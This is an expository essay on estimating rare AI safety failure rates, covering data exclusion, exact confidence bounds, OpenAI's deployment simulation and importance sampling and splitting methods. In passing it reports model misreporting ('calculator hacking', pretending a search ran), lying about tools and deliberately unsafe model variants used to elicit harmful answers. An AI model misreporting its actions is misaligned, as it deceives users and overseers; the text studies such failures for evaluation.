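The evaluator should write these rules before seeing any results, and whoever applies them shouldn't know which records the judge flagged. Otherwise, that person could easily search harder for faults in the failures than in the passes. If a reviewer has to read the output and can't avoid seeing a failure, a second person should check the decision.

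In the psychology paper *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, André (2021) found that removing outliers separately within each group can produce false-positive rates as high as 43% when the groups are compared, while researchers usually aim for 5%. André recommended exclusion rules that ignore the difference the researcher is testing, such as applying one outlier limit to all the data.

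Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, showed that even removing outliers without regard to group can give wrong answers when the groups really differ. In one simulation, removing values more than two standard deviations from the overall mean made the difference between two groups look 18% smaller than it was. The 95% confidence interval contained the true difference only 56% of the time. Karch concluded that researchers should correct or delete erroneous values but never remove a value just for being an outlier.

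*The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination* defends excluding outliers within groups when applying the same limit to everyone would worsen selection bias. It argues that the choice of rule should depend on how the bad data arise, which also supports looking for the cause of an odd record before excluding it.

Karch's objection applies to safety evaluations too. Excluding every conversation longer than 40 turns would remove most of the failures in the invented evaluation, even if the evaluator set the rule in advance and applied it without knowing which conversations had failed. Karch recommends robust statistics instead, but trimmed averages can also remove failures.

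Even justified exclusions can bias the result if faults are more common in long conversations. Suppose a logging bug ruins 50 of the 100 long conversations, regardless of whether they contain failures. Excluding them would lower the expected failure rate from 6.0 to 3.5 per 10,000. The evaluator can correct this by calculating the rate separately for short and long conversations and weighting each by its original share:

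0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0006

This restores the correct rate on average, although the estimate for long conversations now depends on half as many records.

Evaluators also need to report what they excluded. *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors* (Bakker and Wicherts, 2014) examined psychology articles that didn't report removing any data. In 41% of them, the stated sample size didn't match the statistical results, which suggests that researchers often fail to report exclusions or missing data.

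A safety evaluation should report how many records were excluded for each reason, and the failure rate both with and without them. If some excluded records can't be scored, the evaluator can give a range, as with the incoherent answers in emergent misalignment research. Suppose an evaluator excludes 12 of 10,000 records and finds six failures in the rest. The rate is 6 per 10,000 if the excluded records were all safe, but 18 per 10,000 if they were all failures. With a gap that large, someone else should check the reasons for all 12 exclusions before the evaluator reports 6 per 10,000.

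## Counting rare failures and bounding the rate

After accounting for every record and correcting the judge's mistakes, the evaluator has a count of k failures in n records. When failures are rare, even a correct count gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. If the true rate is 6 per 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 16% chance of containing exactly six failures and a 6% chance of containing two or fewer.

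If every record fails independently with probability p, the count follows a binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Evaluators can use this distribution to turn the count into a confidence interval, which is a range for the true rate p. If they repeated the evaluation many times, a valid 95% method would give a range containing p at least 95% of the time.

### Why the usual error bars fail

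The most common confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values roughly follow a bell curve. If the sample contains no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the observed records, gives the same interval because the new samples contain no failures either. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that both methods produce this zero-width interval.

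In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They consider the method acceptable for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but their simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few were close to zero.

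When failures are rare, the reliability of the usual interval depends more on the expected number of failures than on the number of records. The full invented evaluation has about six expected failures, and the interval would contain the true rate about 93% of the time. Removing the 100 long conversations leaves 9,900 records but only about one expected failure, and the interval would then contain even the cleaned population's rate only 63% of the time.

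### Exact intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or more is 2.5%. For six failures in 10,000 records, it runs from 2.2 to 13.1 per 10,000, while the usual interval runs from 1.2 to 10.8.

With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). An evaluator who only wants an upper limit can assign the whole 5% to that side, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The table shows the results for 9,900 records with no failures.

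| Method | Upper limit per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Usual interval or bootstrap | 0 |
| Exact, 95% one-sided | 3.0 |
| Exact, 95% two-sided | 3.7 |
| Bayesian with a uniform prior, 95% two-sided | 3.7 |
| Wilson, 95% two-sided | 3.9 |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that still has some width when no failures are observed, or the Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely. They find the exact interval wider than necessary. The differences are small here, and only the exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage if the records are independent.

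### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This chance is 5% when np is about 3, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. The limit is about 2.3/n for 90% confidence and 4.6/n for 99%.

Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million records without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million records, and two raise it to 6.3 million. A system that meets this limit can still fail to pass. If its true failure rate is one in two million, three million records have a 78% chance of containing at least one failure.

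If the judge misses 10% of failures, the upper limit rises to 3.3/n. If it wrongly flags one safe record in 100,000, three million records will produce about 30 false alarms for people to check.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody experienced in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. A small trial gives a high upper limit however rare the side effect is.

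Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety benchmarks. AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests, so a result with no failures gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one in 174. A system that fails once in 1,000 requests would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

Kaur also asks how strongly a result without failures favours a lower failure rate over a higher one. The likelihood ratio is

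[(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

An evaluator needs 458 prompts without a failure to shift the odds tenfold towards a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. The same shift between rates of 0.5 and 1 per 10,000 takes about 46,000 prompts without a failure. A developer who halves an already rare failure rate will therefore need a very large test to show it.

### The bound after dropping the long conversations

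Suppose the evaluator drops the 100 long conversations and finds no failures in the other 9,900, which happens 37% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then 3.0 per 10,000, half the true rate of 6.0.

That limit is correct for the short conversations but too low for deployment. If the evaluator finds one failure instead of none, the upper limit is 4.8, which is still too low. The evaluator will find zero or one failure in 74% of evaluations, so the limit will be too low at least that often, when it should be too low at most 5% of the time.

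Collecting more data would make this worse. With a million conversations, of which 990,000 remained after cleaning, the upper limit would typically be about 1.2 per 10,000 and would almost never reach 6.0.

Kaur points out that a test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for the kinds of input it included. Without some assumption connecting the test to deployment, the deployment rate could be anything. Here the evaluator knows that the dropped conversations were 1% of the sample, which provides one such connection.

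### Worst-case bounds for missing outcomes

That fact is enough to calculate a range. The overall rate is still (1 − f)k + fr, where f is the missing share and k is the failure rate in the rest. The rate among the missing records, r, could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate must lie between

(1 − f)k and (1 − f)k + f

None of the 9,900 conversations with known outcomes was a failure, and the other 100 outcomes are unknown, so the share of failures in the original 10,000 is between 0 and 1%. This range describes only the sampled conversations. To get an upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, the evaluator can count all 100 missing records as failures and calculate the exact limit, which is about 1.2%.

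The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from 1989 onwards. Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain that when answers are missing, researchers usually can't calculate a single value without untestable assumptions, but they can still calculate bounds. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very wide.

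The range of possible failure rates is always as wide as the share of records that are missing. If 1% of the records are missing, the range spans 100 failures per 10,000 records, about 17 times the true failure rate. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that no method can justify a narrower range without more information or further assumptions.

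*SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many documents meet a description. The system gives no estimate if more than 20% of the sampled documents are too large for its classifier. If just under 20% are too large, the worst-case range for the share of sampled documents that meet the description would be nearly 20 percentage points wide, because all or none of the unclassified documents could meet it.

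The best way to narrow the range is to score some of the dropped records. Suppose the evaluator randomly picks 30 of the 100 long conversations and has people read them. The upper limits below are at 95% confidence and assume the 9,900 short conversations contain no failures.

| Failures found in the 30 | Chance of this result | Possible failures in the original 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 0 to 8 |
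| 1 | 34% | 1 to 13 |
| 2 | 26% | 2 to 17 |

Reading 30 conversations therefore reduces the upper limit from 100 to between 8 and 17 in most cases. The evaluator must choose the 30 at random. If the evaluator read the 30 shortest of the long conversations and found no failures, the other 70 could still all be failures.

Knowing why records are missing can also narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studied HIV rates in Malawi, where some results were missing because of careless data collection, which had nothing to do with whether the person had HIV. Separating those cases from the rest gave tighter bounds. Suppose a storage fault had erased 60 of the 10,000 conversations at random and the judge had refused to score another 40. The evaluator could ignore the 60, leaving 40 unknown outcomes among 9,940, so the bounds would be about 0.4 percentage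 points apart. The table that accounts for every lost record shows which records can be ignored this way. The method doesn't help with the 100 long conversations, because the evaluator removed them for a reason closely related to failure.

### Repeated runs and related records

The binomial formula assumes independent records. Ten answers to the same prompt aren't independent if some prompts are much riskier than others.

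The two systems described earlier both fail 6 times in 10,000, one always on the same few inputs and the other at random on any input. Suppose an evaluator tests each on 1,000 inputs, ten times per input. The system that fails at random has only a 0.2% chance of showing no failures in those 10,000 runs, while the one that fails on the same few inputs has a 55% chance, because the repeated runs add no new inputs.

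A standard correction divides the number of records by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of records per group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. With ten runs per input and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 5,300 independent runs. If the correlation is 1, they are equivalent to 1,000 independent runs.

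Kaur warns that this is an approximation and shouldn't go into an exact interval. It also requires ρ, which an evaluator who sees no failures can't estimate because all the scores are the same. In that case, counting inputs is safer. If none of the 1,000 inputs produced a failure in any run, the upper limit on the share of inputs that fail at least once in ten runs is 0.3%. The failure rate for a single run can't be higher than that share, so the limit holds for it too.

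When there are some failures and the questions fall into related groups, a model that includes the groups works better than the usual interval. Bowyer and colleagues simulated such questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. The usual interval was unreliable for small samples, even with a correction for clustering.

Reports often leave out the counts needed to bound a failure rate. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported failures on four of 328 prompts, with five answers per prompt. The exact interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 could have been harmful.

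Counting turns instead of conversations can cause a similar mistake. The 9,900 short conversations contain 49,500 turns, so finding no failures gives a limit of 3/49,500, or 0.6 per 10,000 turns, which is valid only if turns are independent. With five turns per conversation, this corresponds to 3.0 per 10,000 conversations, the same limit as before.

When a test finds no safety failures in an agent, the conclusion also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after an unsuccessful try. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests that divide a dangerous task into steps and start the agent at each one. Suppose there are four steps and the agent fails all ten tries at each. The evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in deployment. If every failed try sends the agent back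 to the beginning, the results support that claim for at least 169 tries, counted across all steps, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in deployment than in the test.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI is the largest published attempt to measure failure rates on representative conversations. They took conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then checked that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the team measured how often each kind occurred in real use and compared those rates with the simulation's forecasts.

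OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the three earlier models. It reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

In 13 comparisons between models where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times. OpenAI's usual test, made of prompts that had caused failures before, was right 7 times.

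The evidence on exact rates is weaker. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

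The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after release but before looking at the real rates. It later corrected mistakes in the figures used for comparison.

#### Which conversations it left out or shortened

The study excluded chats from business accounts, OpenAI employees and anyone who didn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and traffic from the API and the Codex coding agent. Excluding conversations with attachments probably removed some of the longest inputs, because attachments can make inputs very long. People may also choose temporary chats for more sensitive subjects.

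If these exclusions covered 10% of replies, the worst-case range for all traffic would be ten percentage points wide, which is too wide to be useful for rates measured per 100,000. The published rates are therefore informative about the excluded traffic only if it is similar to the traffic that was included.

The paper describes no limit on conversation length. Because the team sampled individual user messages, a conversation with 100 of them was 20 times as likely to be chosen as one with five. This weighting is right for estimating a rate per reply, and it keeps long conversations in the sample. The team removed everything after the chosen message, but the new model still received the whole conversation before it.

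But the earlier replies in that conversation came from the old model, so the simulation could miss failures that build up through the new model's own replies. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

A separate experiment tested whether the method could work for agents. It used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and another model simulated the results of the agent's commands. When this simulator had access to the original session, the code and other records, a model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than guessing. This suggests that agent simulations can look realistic, but it is weaker evidence that their failure rates are correct.

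#### How rare a failure it can measure

OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. If the evaluator saw one failure, the exact interval for the rate would run from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. With 700,000 conversations, the threshold is about 0.003%, or one in 35,000. A type occurring at that rate would appear 20 times on average and have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. The audit found no new type for GPT-5.4, but the threshold holds only if ten examples are enough for the audit to notice a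 new type. For much rarer failures, they suggest stratified sampling, which draws risky cases more often and then adjusts the estimate to correct for the oversampling.

#### The version with public data

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to help separate common failures from rare ones, even though the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024.

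In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that a failure must occur at a rate of about 0.003% for the sample to have a 95% chance of containing at least one, which is the rule of three. They report that about 67% of the conversations had no more than two user turns. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most related to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat is therefore a poor substitute for the long conversations and agent runs that may matter most.

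### Guaranteed bounds for one prompt

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use a different method to get a lower limit on the failure rate that doesn't depend on sampling luck. They start with one fixed prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the possible answers form a tree, and an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities along its branch.

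The algorithm searches for harmful branches, using the model's internal activity to decide where to look. When it finds one, it adds that branch's probability to a running total. This total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, because the search can miss harmful branches but can't count one twice. The bound holds even if the search is poor, though it is then less useful.

One experiment compared ordinary sampling with the tree search on a request to Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens. At a temperature (the model's randomness setting) of 1.0, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an exact confidence interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of harm. The tree search showed that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million. At a temperature of 0.2, the tree search's lower bound was only about 4 in 10¹⁹.

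The guarantee covers one prompt, one group of decoding settings, one maximum answer length and one definition of harm. In this experiment, the maximum was 128 tokens, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names.

A lower limit on a prompt's failure rate can show that a model is capable of a failure, but it can't show that failures are rare. It is also of little use for estimating failures in deployment unless the evaluator knows how often people send that prompt. If the prompt made up one in a million requests, a lower limit of 4 in 10 million would guarantee only that the overall failure rate is at least 4 in 10 trillion. Nazeri and colleagues leave the extension from single prompts to a population of prompts for future work.

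## Sampling rare cases more heavily and weighting them back

A random sample is inefficient for studying rare failures because most of its records come from uses that almost never fail. An evaluator can instead include a larger share of risky cases than occurs in deployment, then give each one a smaller weight when estimating the failure rate. The estimate still describes deployment if the weights are right and every kind of failure could have been sampled.

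### Stratified sampling

The simplest version divides the uses into groups, called strata, and samples each group separately. If stratum h makes up a share Wₕ of deployment and has a failure rate pₕ, the overall failure rate is the sum of Wₕpₕ over all strata. The evaluator estimates each pₕ from that stratum's records, so a stratum's share of the sample doesn't have to match its share of deployment.

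Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the smallest standard error for a fixed total of n records:

nₕ = n × Wₕsₕ / (sum of Wⱼsⱼ over all strata)

Here sₕ is the standard deviation of the scores in stratum h, which is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) for yes/no outcomes. The invented evaluation has two strata.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deployment (W) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Failure rate (p) | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
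| Standard deviation (s) | 0.0100 | 0.2179 |
| W × s | 0.00990 | 0.00218 |
| Best share of the sample | 82% | 18% |
| Records out of 10,000 | 8,196 | 1,804 |

The standard error is then the sum of the Wₕsₕ divided by √n, or 0.01208/100, which is 1.2 per 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 records has a standard error of 2.4 per 10,000, and it would take a random sample of about 41,000 to get down to 1.2.

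This sample should contain, on average, about 90 failures in long conversations and 0.8 in short ones. Each failure in a long conversation adds 0.06 per 10,000 to the estimate, while each failure in a short one adds 1.2 per 10,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the short conversations, and there is a 44% chance that none of those sampled contains a failure.

The formula requires failure rates that the evaluator doesn't know yet. A small pilot study can supply rough values, and the result isn't very sensitive to them:

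| Share of the sample that is long | Standard error per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 18% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 3.1 |

Long conversations also take more turns to run. With the same average lengths as before (100 turns and 5 turns), the best sample of 10,000 uses about 221,000 turns, compared with 59,500 for a random sample. When the number of turns is limited, the evaluator should divide each Wₕsₕ by the square root of the average number of turns per record in that group. With 59,500 turns, the best choice is about 6,000 short conversations and 295 long ones, which gives a standard error of 1.8. This is still better than 2.4, but the improvement is smaller than with the 221,000-turn sample.

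The evaluator also needs to know each stratum's share of deployment. If long conversations were 2% of use, the true failure rate would be 11 per 10,000, but an evaluator who assumed 1% would estimate about 6. At a 1% share, finding 1,804 long conversations would take a pool of about 180,000 logged conversations. Logged conversations can be sorted by length before the test, but newly simulated ones can't, because their length is known only once they end.

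### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends this idea from a few groups to individual inputs or outputs. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in deployment, and let h(x) be 1 if it is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate μ is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all cases. If the evaluator draws cases from another distribution q, then

μ = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The second sum is an average over draws from q, with each failure weighted by w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The estimate from n draws is therefore the total weight of the failures divided by n. It is correct on average if q can produce every failure that p can.

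The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [Σ p(x)²h(x)/q(x) − μ²]

This becomes zero if q draws only failures and keeps their relative frequencies, because every failure then has weight μ. Nobody can build that sampler without already knowing the failures, but the goal is still a sampler that makes all failures more likely by about the same factor.

A formula from Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separates the two ways of falling short of this ideal:

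variance / μ² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of draws that are failures, and D measures how unevenly the sampler has raised the probabilities of different failures. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the evaluator wants a standard error of 10% of that rate. Ordinary sampling has r = 0.0001 and D = 0, so it needs about a million draws. A sampler with r = 0.5 and D = 1 needs 300 draws. With the same r but D = 100, it needs about 20,000, even though half of its draws are failures.

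The effective sample size expresses uneven weights as a number of equally weighted records:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If 99 failures have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 3.9, so the estimate is about as uncertain as if the evaluator had found only four failures.

### Sampling from a less safe variant

To estimate how often a model answers one request harmfully, an evaluator can draw answers from a less safe variant of the model and weight them by how likely the original model is to give them, relative to the variant. Angell and colleagues did this for the 313 harmful requests described earlier. Their estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

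Brute-force sampling can check the rarest estimates only roughly. With 10,000 samples per request, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 produces one failure on average, and the exact confidence interval for one observed failure runs from 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which brute force found no failures, so it can't show how well the method works on them.

The estimates depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, none intended to get around the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An estimate for a single wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in deployment, where people ask for the same thing in many ways.

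Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion, on two models small enough that they could check the estimates. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often while limiting how far it moved from the original. In their simplest tests, which looked for particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, with training included. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. That is precise enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect a halving of the failure rate.

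Weights become harder to control as answers get longer. The weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens 5% more probability than the variant does, the weight is about 130. In a conversation, the ratios also multiply across the model's replies, so the long conversations in the invented evaluation would be the hardest to study this way.

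#### A less favourable test

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) retested the method from Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They used 1,024 samples per estimate, averaged five runs, and compared the results with 10,000 ordinary samples.

| Type of request | Harmful answers, ordinary sampling | Importance-sampling estimate | Effective sample size |
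|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 5.9 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 4.7 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 1.0 |

The sampler seems to have been poorly suited to these requests. Only 2.34% of its answers to the disinformation requests and 1.88% of its answers to the hate and harassment requests were harmful, so it found failures less often than the original model. Ordinary sampling with 1,024 answers would have found about 27 disinformation failures and 39 hate and harassment failures, all with equal weight. The test shows that importance sampling can be worse than simple counting when the sampler is badly chosen or the failures aren't very rare.

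#### Mixing the two models

Another method uses a less safe variant without weighting its answers. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The evaluator can average the two models' logits and gradually increase the original model's share. Suppose the mixture fails 10% of the time when the original's share is 40%, 1% when it is 60% and 0.1% when it is 80%. Extending the trend to 100% gives an estimated failure rate of 0.01% for the original.

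Extrapolating the trend from a less safe variant lets the evaluator estimate the original model's failure rate without ever seeing it fail, but it assumes that the trend continues, which importance sampling does not. The estimate may also leave out kinds of failure that the variant doesn't have. Suppose the original model gives harmful instructions directly once in a million answers and inside a story once in 100,000, while the variant only gives them directly. Extrapolation would then give an estimate of one in a million, although the true rate is 11 in a million.

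### Sampling risky inputs

Failures can also depend on rare inputs, in which case the evaluator can change how often each input is drawn. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this on models with one to four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code, and the rare event was the model ranking a chosen token as the most likely to come next. The researchers ran over four billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model runs.

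Two importance-sampling methods did best. One raised the probability of individual tokens that pushed the model towards the target, and the other searched for combinations of tokens. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity came next, and ordinary sampling came last. The setting was much simpler than a safety evaluation, because the input distribution was known exactly and each output was a single token.

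Input search has to find some failures before it can weight them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns any input into a seemingly random string. Nobody can find an input that produces one particular string, although the string's probability is easy to work out. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that for the rarest outputs, input search often finds no trigger and gives an estimate of zero. The paper's method did best on two of three small models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Another method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in an audit for catastrophic failures.

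Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to school maths questions in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, whose title refers to 99.999% accuracy. They varied the names and numbers in question templates to make about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were highly concentrated. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The sampler started with all versions equally likely, then shifted over ten rounds towards the values that appeared in failures.

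For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, this reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. For every other combination of model and template, the factor was at most about 17 and often close to 1. The largest gain also depended on counting a failure only when a majority vote over 16 answers was wrong. With votes over four answers, the factor for the same model and template was about 1.1 to 1.3.

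Voting filters out random mistakes and leaves the ones a model repeats, which are easier for the sampler to find. A chatbot that gives each user one answer makes both kinds of mistake, and Kim and colleagues warn that their method may work less well without voting. Their failure rates are also for an even mix of invented questions, so estimating failure rates in real use would require knowing how often people ask each version.

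### Splitting

Splitting, also called subset simulation, reaches a very rare event through a series of less rare ones. If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are rising levels of severity, then

P(above L₃) = P(above L₁) × P(above L₂, given above L₁) × P(above L₃, given above L₂)

A one-in-a-million event can therefore be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. With 1,000 independent records per step, the relative standard error would be about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 19 million records to reach the same error.

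*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses this approach in a method called RareTrap, which measures how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. It works in four stages:

1. Turn lists of 200 random numbers into 1,000 prompts, using the vocabulary of a second language model.
2. Send the prompts to the tested model and keep the 100 that give the longest or most repetitive answers.
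3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts. Accept a change only if the new answer is still above the current level, and otherwise count the old prompt again.
4. Once there are 1,000 records above that level, raise the level and repeat.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The first three steps each had a probability of 0.1 and the last had 0.335, so the estimated chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. The estimate used 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such answer.

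The relative standard error would be about 17% if the records at each level were independent, but it is larger because the later prompts are variations on the earlier ones. In four comparisons at higher probabilities, the average estimate from five runs agreed with ordinary sampling. The paper doesn't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events, and it notes that tied scores can bias the result.

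The prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a formula, so RareTrap's probabilities don't measure how often real users get such answers. The paper calls them "controlled reference measures". Changing the second model also changes the prompts. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of a very long answer was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. Researchers can still use the results to compare models on the same prompts.

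RareTrap's results also show how cleaning could remove a real failure. In nearly every GPT-5.4 answer that reached the 20,000-token limit, hidden reasoning used all the tokens, so the user would have received no text. An evaluator who deleted empty answers as faulty records would delete almost all of these failures.

#### Splitting an answer while the model writes it

Liu and colleagues apply splitting to a single request. Their method starts many answers, pauses them at regular points, and groups those that seem about equally likely to end in failure. It then copies answers in groups that have few and drops some in groups that have many. The copies share their group's weight, so if one unfinished answer with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten, each copy has a weight of 0.001.

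The original model writes every token, so the method doesn't need a less safe variant. The estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it very noisy. In a test with a small story-writing model and a failure probability of about 1 in 80,000, the better versions were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A partly written story often gives little sign of how it will end, and a version that grouped stories only by how toxic they already were was about 2.6 times less efficient than ordinary sampling.

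Splitting needs a score that rises before the failure happens. An agent that suddenly deletes a database may have shown nothing unusual a step earlier. A yes/no score for deletion would have no intermediate levels.

### When the weights hide failures

A sampler can look precise because it missed the failures that would have increased its estimated error. Suppose an evaluator knows that long conversations are risky and tests 9,990 of them but only 10 short ones. A failure in a short conversation would have a weight of 990, compared with 0.01 for a failure in a long one.

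| Failures in the 10 short conversations | Chance | Estimated rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | about 5 |
| One | 0.1% | about 995 |

The estimate is correct on average, at 6 per 10,000, but nearly every individual evaluation gives about 5. The apparent standard error is then 0.2, while the true standard error is 31.

The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either. It is about 500, because the evaluator finds about 500 failures, all with the same weight. A low effective sample size shows that an estimate is unreliable, but an estimate with a high one can be unreliable too. In the story-writing test by Liu and colleagues, one version beat ordinary sampling and another did worse, yet both had an effective sample size of 751. Yang and colleagues likewise say of their own method that the weights of the failures found can't show whether the sampler has missed others.

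A sampler can also miss failures when the definition of failure changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues first estimated the rate of stories above a high toxicity threshold, then reused the same samples for lower thresholds. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate that was 3% off at the original threshold but 58% too low at the lowest, because its sampler had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Most of the splitting estimates were within 3% of the correct rate at the lowest threshold.

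#### Clipping large weights

A common response to very large weights is to cap them, which is a form of winsorizing. Capping can lower an estimated failure rate but not raise it, because each failure whose weight w is above the cap c counts for w − c less, and no other weight increases to offset this.

In the example with 10 short conversations, a cap of 100 reduces the true standard error from 31 to about 3 per 10,000. It also lowers the average estimate from 6.0 to 5.1, because it removes about 90% of the short conversations' contribution. In the rare evaluation that finds a failure in a short conversation, the capped estimate is usually closer to the truth. The evaluator should still report the result with and without the cap.

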